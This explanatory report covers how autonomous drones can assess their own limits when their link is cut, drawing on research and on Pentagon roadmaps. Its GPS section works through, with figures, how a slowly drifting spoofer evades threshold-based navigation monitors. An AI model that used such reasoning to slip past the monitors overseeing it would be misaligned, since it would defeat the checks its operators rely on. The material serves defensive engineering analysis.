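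These limits make self-assessment useful even when the link works. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked photographs. The robot covered an average of 569 square metres in ten minutes when it never asked for help, and 596 when it asked according to fixed rules, such as having barely moved for 12 seconds. It covered 678 when it used a learned policy based on how well it could progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful. The learned policy also made fewer requests than the fixed rules, about 11 per session instead of 17.

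Self-assessment therefore matters more when the link is lost, but it is also useful when the link works. An operator responsible for twenty drones can give each only occasional attention, and can use that attention better if the drones can identify their own difficulties.

### Confining the mission in advance

Commanders can reduce errors without relying on the machine to assess itself, by limiting where it goes, how long it operates and what it may do. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar flights, suppose all the unfamiliar conditions lie north of a river. A rule that keeps the drone south of the river yields the full 6.3, as much as perfect self-assessment would, and engineers can check the rule far more easily.

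Preset limits work when the cause of failure depends on something planners know before launch. A drone photographing a fixed list of bridges in forecast good weather has little need to judge its own competence. A time limit is especially dependable because a clock keeps running when GPS fails. A map boundary is less dependable because a drone relying on inertial sensors may cross it without detecting the error. Planners can move the boundary inwards to allow for sensor drift, but the usable area shrinks as the flight gets longer.

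Limits also exclude missions that would have gone well. If a rule prevents every unfamiliar flight but also a third of the familiar ones, the average falls to 4.2, slightly worse than with no rule. The Defense Science Board described the same trade-off in buying autonomous systems, where tighter design constraints make a programme more likely to succeed but may limit how useful the result is. In slides from an earlier study, the Board warned that tuning a system for well-understood situations gives more precise results in those situations but leads to "increased brittleness".

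Self-assessment works better than preset limits when the cause of failure varies within the permitted area and planners can't predict it. Smoke, a new kind of decoy or a convoy of refugees could appear anywhere in that area. Setting limits first is still useful, because it reduces the number of strange situations the machine has to recognise.

### Accepting failures from cheap machines

A commander can also buy machines cheap enough to lose. If a failure means a loss of 5 instead of 90, the threshold falls to 5/15, or about 0.33. A drone with a true 0.7 chance of success should then proceed, for an average gain of 5.5, and it will do so whether it estimates that chance at 0.7 or 0.95. For a small reconnaissance drone over an empty battlefield, the money for self-assessment would probably be better spent on more drones.

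But C has to include everything the failure damages, which can be much more than the price of the machine. In August 2026 a drone entered Romania and crashed in an uninhabited part of Tulcea county (Singsit, 2026, *Drone enters Romanian airspace and crashes in Tulcea near Ukraine border*). The same crash in a village would have done far more damage. On 27 November, Cole (2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*) reported that a drone had briefly crossed into Latvia. NATO fighters took off, Latvia launched an interceptor drone, and Estonia sounded an alert across six counties amid a Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region. The incident shows how much trouble a stray drone can cause other people, whatever its price, but it isn't evidence of a navigation failure, because Latvia's military did not identify the drone's origin.

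Sending more drones helps only if they fail for different reasons. If five drones each have a 70% chance of success and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed 99.8% of the time. If all five run the same software and fail in the same conditions, such as fog, they will all fail 30% of the time. An enemy decoy that fools one of them will also fool the others.

### Sending a crew

A crewed aircraft carries its operator, so jamming the datalink can't separate the two. If the crew catches every error, the mission in the example yields 7 before counting the danger to the crew. Suppose losing the aircraft and its crew counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. A chance of loss above 0.7% then makes the flight worse than not going. Sending a crew is therefore the better choice where air defences are weak or the mission is worth much more than 10, but a poor choice in the heavily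 defended areas that prompted the argument for autonomy.

People on the scene can also misjudge a situation. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A compromise is to have a pilot direct several drones from a nearby crewed aircraft, over a link short enough to be hard to jam. The pilot can stay further from the defences than the drones. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* doubts that a fighter pilot in combat would have time to supervise them properly, and warns that the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly listed as a target. A drone that flagged doubtful identifications would reduce that risk, so this arrangement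 needs some self-assessment too.

All three alternatives to self-assessment are hard to apply when an uncrewed aircraft is searching for mobile missile launchers. Planners can confine the aircraft to a valley, but they can't know what will be parked there. The aircraft may be cheap to replace, but striking the wrong vehicle would be a serious mistake. The defences around the launchers are a strong reason not to send a crew. If the aircraft can return safely, it should need high confidence to attack, so the decision depends on whether that much confidence in a particular identification is justified.

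## How can a machine detect its limits and switch to a safer behaviour?

An aircraft that has lost its link can still check its position, how well it is recognising objects and how likely its plan is to succeed. Each check compares a measurement with an expected value. If the difference is large enough, software can hand control to a simpler backup.

### Checking the position

A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites. With a fifth, it can check for faults by calculating a position, working out how far each satellite should be from there, and comparing these distances with the ones it measured. If one satellite broadcasts the wrong time, the five distances usually won't fit any single position. With six satellites, the receiver can also find the faulty one and carry on without it. Civil aviation uses this method,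 called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), with an alarm threshold that allows a false-alarm probability of 1 in 15,000.

RAIM was designed to detect faulty satellites, and the usual version assumes that only one signal is wrong. A spoofer that imitates all the satellites can make every distance consistent with the same false position, so RAIM detects no fault.

The aircraft therefore has to compare GPS with something else. Navigation software usually predicts the next position from the last one and the inertial sensors, then tests the GPS measurement against the prediction:

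score = (measured position − predicted position)² / variance

The score is the squared difference between the measurement and the prediction, divided by the variance expected from ordinary errors. If the measurement and the prediction each have a standard deviation of 5 m, and their errors are independent, that variance is 25 + 25 = 50. Ordinary errors push the score above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the software can reject anything higher. If a spoofer shifts the position by 30 m at once, the score is 900/50 = 18 and the software rejects the measurement, but a 3 m step scores only 9/50 = 0.18 and passes.

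Once a false measurement passes, it affects the next prediction. If the software trusts the prediction and the measurement equally, it moves its estimate halfway towards the measurement and predicts from there. If the spoofer shifts the measurement by another 3 m at every update, the difference between measurement and prediction settles at 6 m, which scores only 0.72. Without random noise, the estimate is wrong by 177 m after 60 updates, and no measurement has scored above 0.72.

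Averaging over many updates can reveal such a drift, because random errors mostly cancel, leaving the steady difference. Averaging N independent differences divides the variance by N. The table shows how many updates the software must average, once the difference has settled, to reach a score of 7.2, just above the threshold.

| Drift per update | Settled difference | Score of one update | Updates to average | Drift over those updates |
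| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m | 6 m | 0.72 | 10 | 30 m |
| 1 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 90 | 90 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.007 | 1,000 | 300 m |

A drift ten times slower takes a hundred times as long to detect and moves the aircraft ten times as far in the meantime. A spoofer therefore does better by working slowly, provided it can stay close enough to keep transmitting. An inertial system that never takes corrections from GPS would be immune to the spoofer, but the one with the 1 milli-g accelerometer was 1.8 km off after ten minutes, so it couldn't detect a 300 m error.

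*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) works out when a spoofed signal passes a navigation filter's test. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* warns that attacks that mimic natural GPS drift can escape threshold-based monitors.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, looked for a different symptom, a change in a drone's estimates of how well the rest of its flight would go. They trained a simulated drone to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle, and part of its software made these estimates from its current position. After 100 seconds, a simulated attacker began to shift the drone's GPS position over 50 time steps, and the estimates fell. The detector continually updated the probabilities of how long ago the pattern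 of estimates had last changed, and raised an alarm when a recent change was most likely. Panda and Guo report better accuracy than conventional spoofing detectors, with fewer false alarms and misses. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, since strong wind could also lower the estimates. An attacker who took 1,000 steps instead of 50 might cause no clear change.

### Checking what the camera sees

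Recognition software usually produces a raw score for each type of object it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, by dividing e^score for each type by the sum of e^score for all types. If the software has learned only two types, and an object scores 6 for "missile launcher" and 2 for "lorry", the launcher's share is 98%. People often read this share as the software's confidence. But the software must divide 100% between those two types even when the object is a tractor, and it may well give "missile launcher" 98%.

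A separate monitor can look for signs that a picture is unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach path the software is designed for, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway. The second measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, variety and amount of edge detail, and rejects values at the extremes of the training set. The third runs after the recognition software and compares that software's internal values with those from correct detections.

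They overlap less than one might expect. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to 2,212 test pictures. The position monitor can't detect any of these, because an approach can follow exactly the right path even when the picture is degraded. The envelope of competence was also hard to define, even in this simple setting. Only 64% of the 12,212 pictures in the original training set met the conditions the engineers had written for the software.

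A picture's unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to whether software will misread it. Dario and colleagues point out that software can handle some unfamiliar pictures correctly and fail on familiar ones.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured how well existing tools detect unfamiliar aerial pictures. They trained networks to classify scenes from one collection and tested them on others, using only scene types that the collections shared. On one of the new collections, a small network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and the accuracy of a larger network with a different design fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

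Six methods were then used with the small network to identify new pictures one at a time. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, they rated the unfamiliar one as stranger 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 83 to 88% of the other. With a strict threshold, a drone using such a detector would switch to its safer behaviour in most familiar scenes. With a lenient one, it would carry on in most unfamiliar scenes. Using the last section's payoffs for familiar and unfamiliar flights, a strict threshold would save about 2 per flight and lose about 5.

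Tools that compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the training set did much better, and generally improved as the groups grew. But a drone has to collect the group first, and one that flies at 50 metres a second and takes one useful picture a second covers 800 metres while collecting 16. A group test can show that the drone has flown into unfamiliar terrain, but not that one particular vehicle is unlike anything in the training set.

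### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, which contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. It works like this:

1. Engineers collect 99 pictures with known answers that the software did not train on.
2. For each picture, they calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the share that the software gave the right answer.
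3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new picture, the software lists every label with a strangeness score of 0.8 or less, which means every label with a share of at least 20%.

If a vehicle scores 70% for launcher, 25% for lorry and 5% for tractor, the list contains launcher and lorry, so the drone has a reason not to attack. If the vehicle scores 96% for launcher, the list contains only launcher.

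If the new picture is of the same kind as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest. The guarantee does not depend on how good the recognition software is, but poor software produces longer lists. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same reasoning to let engineers choose the miss rate of a warning system for test flights.

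However, the 90% is an average over all pictures. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 80 get a list of two labels that includes the right one, and 20 get a single label. The guarantee allows ten misses, and all ten could be among the 20. Half of the drone's apparently certain identifications, the ones it would act on, would then be wrong.

Evidence from aerial images is encouraging when conditions stay the same. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tested conformal prediction on single frames from drone videos of seven kinds of event, including floods, fires and traffic collisions. The resulting lists of possible labels were informative even with relatively few labelled examples. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident probabilities, did not consistently shorten the lists.

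*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) applied the method to a camera system that estimates the position of a refuelling attachment. It used 481 samples to set error margins of 8 to 12 cm, which were meant to cover 90% of cases. On one further flight, the margins covered 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. The paper acknowledges that this flight did not meet the method's central assumption, because samples from one run depend on each other and the controller had changed. The dependence also makes the 790 samples much weaker evidence than 790 separate flights would be.

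Conformal prediction's central assumption, called exchangeability, is that new cases are so similar to the calibration cases that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the method's guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed on images from a different source, and also when only the mix of diagnoses changed.

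An enemy can break the assumption in both ways, by using new camouflage to change how vehicles look or by adding decoys to change the mix, even if each decoy looks exactly like those in the calibration pictures. Suppose decoys make up 10% of the calibration set, and the list leaves out the right label for every decoy but for nothing else. Coverage is 90%, but it falls to 70% if the enemy fields enough decoys to make up 30% of what the drone sees. As with ordinary calibration, correcting this in flight would take labelled examples that a drone out of contact can't get. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions versions of conformal prediction designed to withstand deliberate tampering with the image, but these help against small changes to a picture, not changes as large as a new type of decoy.

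### Estimating whether the task will succeed

A drone can locate itself correctly and recognise everything around it but still be following a plan that will fail, for instance because a headwind is using up its fuel. Software can estimate the chance of failure by simulating the plan many times with random variations and counting how often it fails.

Matthew Aitken, Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and others at the University of Colorado Boulder built a framework around this idea, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It has five parts: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning software, the accuracy of the machine's model of the world, the match between the task and what the user wanted, and past performance. For the expected outcome, an evaluator sets a minimum acceptable result. Let U be the average amount by which simulated results exceed that minimum, counting a shortfall as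 zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting a success as zero. In its simplest form, the measure that Israelsen and colleagues use is then

confidence = (U − L) / (U + L)

which runs from −1 to 1. In the last section's example, success earned 10 and failure lost 90. With a minimum of 0 and a 0.7 chance of success, U is 7 and L is 27, so confidence is −0.59. With a 0.9 chance both are 9 and confidence is 0, which matches the 0.9 fallback threshold. This is no accident, because U − L is the average result minus the minimum. Confidence is therefore positive exactly when continuing beats a fallback worth the minimum.

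The measure reflects the size of gains and losses as well as their likelihood, though, so it is not the probability of success. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the result is equally likely to be +25 or −5, and confidence is 0.67 even though the machine falls short half the time. That is reasonable if a shortfall of 5 is a small matter. If it stands for hitting the wrong vehicle, the designers have set the penalty far too low, and the simulation can't correct their mistake.

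A simulated delivery truck that has to cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer illustrates the measure. In 10,000 runs of one case, the truck was caught slightly more often than it got through, so confidence was negative even though the truck was following the best plan available. Low confidence can therefore mean that the task is hard, even when the software is working correctly.

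Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such estimates help people. They had 155 online participants take a simulated robot past craters and debris. Participants could drive it, let it drive itself or abort. For some tasks the robot first ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence in words, from "very bad" to "very good". With these reports, participants failed significantly less often but aborted more often. The study's bonus scheme penalised this fallback too, taking away 3 points for an abort and 5 for a failure, so the reports had to prevent three failures to offset five extra aborts.

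An estimate made before departure goes out of date when conditions change. The robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) therefore checks once a second whether it is where its simulation predicted. It uses the simulation to calculate the probability of being at least as far from the predicted position as it is now. If it is two standard deviations away, that probability is 4.6%. When the probability drops below a threshold (5% in a live demonstration), the robot adds any obstacles it has seen to its model and simulates the rest of the task again.

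The check worked well in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs for each condition. The figures below are averages, where 1 means events matched the prediction.

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The check took 0.003 seconds, but re-estimating the outcome with a new round of ten simulations took 46 seconds on average. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second would cover 2.3 km in that time. In the live trials, a laptop separate from the robot did these calculations, and cameras in the room measured the robot's position. A drone without a link would have to carry the computer and find its own position.

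The demonstration also relied on a human operator. When a cardboard box blocked its path, the robot reported "very bad confidence" and the operator drove it around the box. Without contact with the operator, the same robot could detect that it was stuck but could do little about it.

*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) also simulates the task, and estimates both the chance of success and the most probable point of failure. Knowing that point would help a drone decide to turn back before reaching it. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have the robot track whether its designers' assumptions still hold, and a model predicts success by comparing the pattern with earlier trials. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a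 second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction is right, based partly on how far the present case lies from the nearest earlier trials. That distance is a sensible warning sign, but the second model also learns from past cases, so it too is least reliable when the situation is new.

### Learning from human feedback

A machine can also learn its limits from the people who supervise it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does the task. At the second, a person approves each action in advance. At the third, a person watches and can override the machine, and at the highest, the machine acts unsupervised. The system learns from approvals, disapprovals and overrides how likely a person is to step in. It treats human help as a penalty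 and looks for the plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty. As a safeguard, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) formally bars the plan from using any level of autonomy that the system's rules don't allow for that action in that situation.

Learning this way takes a lot of feedback. If a supervisor would reject 10% of a machine's actions, the chance of 29 approvals in a row is just under 5%. So it takes about 29 straight approvals to be reasonably sure that the rejection rate is below 10%, and 299 to be equally sure that it is below 1%. Each kind of situation needs its own count, and the figures assume that the supervisor notices the machine's errors.

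A competence-aware system therefore needs a link, or a person nearby, while it learns. On a later flight without a link, it can use what it learned, but only in situations like those it encountered under supervision. Simulation needs no feedback during the flight, although people have to build the model beforehand. Conformal prediction needs people to label calibration pictures, and they can also do this before take-off.

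### Switching to a backup

Detecting a problem is useful only if the aircraft can then do something safer, and runtime assurance provides a way to switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system for unmanned aircraft in which a complex controller flies while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe envelope. If it is, the monitor hands over to a simple recovery controller, which might only level the wings and climb. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and recovery controller work, rather than prove that the complex controller never makes a mistake. This should be easier, because predicting whether an aircraft is safe for the next few seconds is much simpler than flying a whole route.

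The switch has to come while the backup can still recover. Take an aircraft that flies straight towards a border it must not cross, at 50 metres a second. If the backup turns away with a 45-degree bank, the aircraft follows a circle with a radius of

speed² / (g × tan 45°) = 2,500 / 9.8 ≈ 255 m

so it gets 255 m closer before it is flying parallel to the border. If the switch takes a second, that adds 50 m. In still air and with a perfect position, the monitor has to act at least 305 m from the border. With a position error of 515 m, like that of the magnetic system in the Australian flight trial, the distance becomes 820 m. After ten minutes on the 1 milli-g accelerometer, it is more than 2 km.

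Switching too early is also a problem, because the backup can't do the mission. A very cautious rule would switch to the backup on many flights that were never in danger. The 2020 paper is mainly about software that learns to balance the risks of switching too early and too late.

The best-known flight-tested example applies the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has still not pulled up when it is almost too late to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. Acting this late avoids interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. In May 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard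 turn over Arizona.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a similar arrangement for a flight test in which a neural network steers the aircraft. If the network's command would break a boundary or collision rule, a filter replaces it with the closest safe command. If the aircraft still breaks a limit, a separate monitor can pass control to a human safety pilot. The filter would work without a communications link, but the pilot would need one to take control unless they were on board.

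Runtime assurance suits limits that engineers can write as numbers, such as height, speed and distance from a border. A rule against attacking the wrong vehicle is much harder to express numerically. To enforce such a rule, the monitor would have to rely on the recognition checks above and act before the aircraft released an unguided bomb, because a backup controller can't recall the bomb after release.

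### When the same cause defeats the task and the monitor

Conditions that make a machine fail can also disable the monitor that should detect the failure. Suppose the task fails 10% of the time and the monitor misses one failure in ten. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, 1% of attempts end in an undetected failure. Now suppose that half of the failures come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as smoke. That half, 5% of attempts, goes undetected, and the monitor still misses one in ten of the rest, which adds 0.5% for a total of 5.5%. Even if the monitor caught every failure from other causes, the total would only fall to 5%.

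Many of the designs above rely on the same sensor data or network outputs as the task they check. Dario and colleagues' approach-path monitor assumes a GPS-like sensor, so a spoofer could make a wrong approach look right. The wheeled robot compares its measured position with a prediction, and the two would still agree if the measurement drifted slowly enough. Several of the methods that Almansour and Tonguz tested use only the network's final scores, so they can't tell a decoy from a real launcher if the network gives both the same scores.

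Independent sensors are the most direct remedy. *SCORE* (2026), a study of drone flight in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, notes that conformal prediction can't certify that a drone will avoid obstacles its sensors don't perceive. No finite safety margin can provide that assurance when a sensor is blinded, so the study combines several sensors. These have to fail for different reasons, since a second camera, for example, doesn't help in fog. Each extra sensor also adds weight and uses power, and a drone may have little room for either.

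Simpler monitors, like the time limit in the last section, have fewer ways to fail. A brightness check can detect a covered lens without recognising anything in the picture. But neither would detect a good decoy. Simple monitors are therefore better at protecting the aircraft and the people below it than at preventing a mistaken attack.

Designers can also set cautious thresholds and treat missing evidence as a warning. The aircraft would then switch to its safer behaviour when a sensor stops sending data, without waiting for a sign of error. This is the only one of the three remedies that allows for causes of failure nobody has identified, but an enemy can exploit it. If smoke over a target makes every drone turn back, the enemy can protect the target by making smoke, much as it can jam a datalink to trigger a return to base.

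## How did the argument enter Pentagon autonomy roadmaps?

Enemy jamming was a minor theme in the Pentagon's early plans for autonomy. In 2005 its planners wanted smarter machines mainly because each unmanned aircraft needed so many people on the ground. Jamming became a leading reason for autonomy only after 2011. The worry that a machine might not recognise its own limits arose separately, mostly in discussions of testing and trust.

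The best record of these reasons is a series of roadmaps, public plans in which the Department of Defense told the services and industry what unmanned technology it hoped to see over the next 25 years. Officials had to justify autonomy in these plans, so the roadmaps show which arguments were persuasive at the time. They are weaker evidence of what anyone built. For example, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) describes imaginary missions from the 2030s but says they are not requirements, and it leaves the services to decide which needs to fund.

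### Saving people and protecting links

In its 2005 roadmap, the Office of the Secretary of Defense described two ways to compensate for the missing pilot. The Global Hawk relied mainly on its on-board processors, and the Predator mainly on a datalink to a pilot on the ground. The office did not cite enemy jamming as a reason to build more aircraft like the Global Hawk, although a better computer can partly replace a link. It argued instead that a more intelligent aircraft could take on harder tasks with less oversight, so one person could supervise several. It also argued that combat aircraft needed autonomy because delivering weapons involves many decisions in a short time.

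The roadmap's appendix on survivability warns that an enemy could jam or break into datalinks, and that the jamming or destruction of a GPS satellite would bring most unmanned operations "to a rapid halt". It also lists 17 design features that could help an aircraft survive. These include quieter aircraft, fire walls and self-sealing fuel tanks, but not navigation without GPS or software that could carry on without a pilot. The list is partial, but the roadmap's only goal that deals with jamming is to field better-protected datalinks.

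Research budgets give a similar impression. For fiscal years 2004 to 2009, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported about $12 million for navigation, landing and ground operations without GPS, compared with $58 million for checking flight-critical software and $74 million for "health management" and adaptive control. The comparison is rough because the roadmap's data were incomplete and other laboratories may have funded related work.

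Health management, which is software that monitors an aircraft's own equipment, was level 2 on a ten-level scale of autonomy that ran from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms. It is an early and narrow form of self-assessment that can detect a failing engine but not a mistaken identification. In small drones, it was meant partly to warn the operator when the aircraft could not complete its mission, so that commanders could send another, but the operator can receive that warning only if the link works.

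Two years later, the Department of Defense published its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, which combined the plans for air, ground and sea vehicles. It credits autonomy with "minimizing manning and bandwidth requirements" and with extending operations beyond line of sight. Communications had now become a reason for autonomy, but mainly because unmanned vehicles were outgrowing the available radio frequencies. The department wrote that the unmanned systems community "must wean itself from the telecommunication bandwidth". In a passage on crowded spectrum, it added that many types of unmanned aircraft, from the large Global Hawk to the small ScanEagle, had each lost at least one aircraft to frequency interference or misuse.

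An operator who steers a bomb-disposal robot's arm by camera usually needs a line-of-sight link, and so has to stand close enough to be in danger from the bomb. The department wanted robotic arms that could grasp and twist without step-by-step commands. In this case the link's limited range did support the argument for autonomy, even if no enemy attacked the link.

An aircraft that recognises a vehicle by itself can send a line of text instead of video, which helps with both crowded frequencies and jamming. The 2011 edition of the roadmap estimated that video takes roughly ten times as much bandwidth as the data for controlling an aircraft. If an aircraft sends a tenth as many bits with the same transmitter power, each bit carries ten times the energy, so the downlink can tolerate about 10 dB more jamming. That could keep a degraded link usable, but not one that the enemy has blocked completely.

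Sending text instead of video also removes a check, because nobody can compare the report with the picture. The Department of Defense recognised this in 2007, when it wrote that rules of engagement would have to change so that people could "trust" a future system's text report rather than its video. That left open how anyone would know when to doubt a particular report. One answer would be for the machine to attach a well-calibrated confidence level to each report, which would be useful even while the link still worked.

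The department's remedy for attacks on the link itself was a more secure link, as it had been since 2005. The department called securing command links a "daunting challenge" and warned that an insecure link could lead to a vehicle being delayed, diverted, destroyed or captured.

### The Air Force runs short of pilots

The shortage of people was acute in the Air Force because it was adding patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan as fast as it could. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* of 2009 set out a vision of "increasingly automated, modular, globally connected" systems that would make the service leaner. Under this plan, crews would be able to reach their aircraft, and autonomy would let fewer people stay in charge of more of them.

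In 2010 the Air Force released *Technology Horizons*, a year-long study of where to direct its science and technology spending. The study called greater autonomy the "single greatest theme" to emerge. According to the Department of Defense's summary a year later, the expected benefits were faster decisions, fewer people and lower costs.

The department's 2011 roadmap shows how large the labour problem had become. The Air Force was aiming for 65 round-the-clock patrols and said it needed 1,750 pilots to maintain them, about 27 per patrol. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, said the trend "cannot continue indefinitely". The patrols also needed analysts to watch the video. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that an analyst "sits there and stares at Death TV for hours on end", and called it a waste of manpower.

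If better software had let one pilot supervise four aircraft, the Air Force would have needed, in the simplest case, about 440 pilots for the same patrols. But that saving depends on working links, since a pilot can't supervise an aircraft that is out of contact. The pilot also has to know which of the four needs attention. An aircraft that can recognise its own difficulties helps the pilot do this, as the experiment with the four-legged robot showed on a small scale. Self-assessment is therefore useful for reducing the number of pilots, which is a separate reason from jamming.

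### Two warnings three pages apart

In the executive summary of its 2011 roadmap, the Department of Defense gave three reasons for more autonomy: to reduce the burden on manpower, to rely less on "full-time high-speed communications links", and to speed up decisions. The second reason applies to bandwidth shortages as well as attacks on communications. The chapter on autonomy mentions jamming in only one sentence, which lists caves, water and "areas with enemy jamming or degraded communications" as examples of places where outside control is very limited and autonomy can enable operations.

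The roadmap gave jamming so little space partly because of the kind of war it forecast. It expected opponents to rely less on conventional battles and more on tactics that frustrated American aims without direct confrontation, which describes insurgents better than a state with powerful jammers.

In one of the imaginary missions, an undersea glider tethers itself to a foreign submarine, gets towed along, and rises every three hours to report its position. A relay aircraft at 75,000 feet, which can stay on station for two months, picks up the reports. When the submarine is about to carry the glider out of range, commanders move the relay. They later decide to sacrifice the glider to keep following the submarine. The glider works alone for three hours at a time, but people make the important decisions, and nobody jams the relay.

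Three pages after the sentence on jamming, the authors give their main warning about software, which is that machines can't step outside a problem and reconsider a new situation in light of the commander's intent. Algorithms that excel at specific problems therefore "may fail, and fail badly" in situations nobody programmed them for. Self-assessment is supposed to address essentially this danger.

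The department proposed testing the systems under realistic conditions, with "red teams", groups who play the enemy, looking for unexpected behaviour. Engineers would add safeguards to limit the damage from failures. The roadmap says that no testing process can guarantee error-free operation of a complex system, and calls for policy guidelines to ensure that a system "continues to operate appropriately" when it meets something unforeseen. Following such a guideline requires recognising that the situation is unforeseen, which a person might do while the communications link works.

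The authors warned that autonomy could cause a loss of human attention to "vital oversight". They gave volcanic ash as an example of something that software might handle badly, because nobody can reliably predict its spread at the start of an eruption. An alert operator would divert the aircraft, but the authors worried that the operator might not be alert. Cutting the operator off altogether would make the same problem worse. The authors' sentence on jamming and their warning about bad failures supplied both premises of the argument for self-assessment, but they did not connect them.

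The roadmaps came closest to describing self-assessment in a technical passage on combining data from several sensors. A camera pointed at the sun produces useless images, so the software should detect this and give more weight to other sensors. This is a limited form of self-assessment, applied to one instrument at a time. The department said that machines could not yet combine and interpret sensor data as it wanted.

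### The Defense Science Board looks at brittleness

The 2011 roadmap's chapter on autonomy opens by citing a March 2010 memorandum in which the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board to study how the department could make the most of autonomy. The board responded with *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012).

The Board's task force concluded that the services were not using autonomy enough. The reasons it gave included poor design, badly coordinated research, and the services' rush to send unmanned systems to war. Automatic return to base, the simplest scripted response to a loss of communications, was one of several proven functions that the services had not fully exploited by 2012. The task force also found that they used autonomy inconsistently from one type of vehicle to another.

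The task force gave communications more prominence than the 2011 roadmap had. Its co-chairmen warned that most experience with unmanned systems came from "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority". They told developers and operators to consider physical attack, jamming and cyber-attack. The Defense Science Board also recommended that the services set up red teams to study how an enemy would respond to American systems. These recommendations treat jamming as a weakness of existing drones, so a programme manager could act on them by buying a better radio, without making the drones more autonomous.

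At sea, however, the Board wrote that communications face physical limits that technology "cannot overcome", and that these limits essentially require greater autonomy. This is the most direct argument from poor links to autonomy in the roadmaps and studies up to 2012.

The Board's other main concern was brittleness, the tendency of a system to perform well in the situations its designers expected and fail abruptly outside them. The Board said many current designs had this flaw, and that systems with greater autonomy had introduced new kinds of failure, some of which had contributed to deaths from friendly fire. It cited research on the Patriot air-defence missile, which had operated with a high degree of automation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

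The Board listed communication links, cyber threats and a lack of self-defence as the main external vulnerabilities of unmanned systems, and software errors, brittleness and concerns about collateral damage as the main internal limitations. This division makes sense for assigning the problems to different engineers, but it hides how they interact. A brittle recognition program is much more dangerous when jamming has cut off the person who would have caught its mistakes.

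Elsewhere the Board argued that more on-board processing would make unmanned systems more robust, because they performed many functions on the ground, over a communications link, and this often made their operations brittle. More on-board processing does help if the software works. If the software is brittle, moving it on board removes its dependence on the link, but the software can still fail.

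The Board also recommended abandoning "levels of autonomy", such as the ten in the 2005 roadmap and the four in the 2011 one. It argued that a vehicle can be at several levels at once, because a person may control one function while software controls another, and that this division can change during a mission. A lost link is easier to understand function by function than on a single scale. When the link fails, a drone might keep steering and avoiding other aircraft by itself but suspend any function for which its designers required a person, such as choosing a target.

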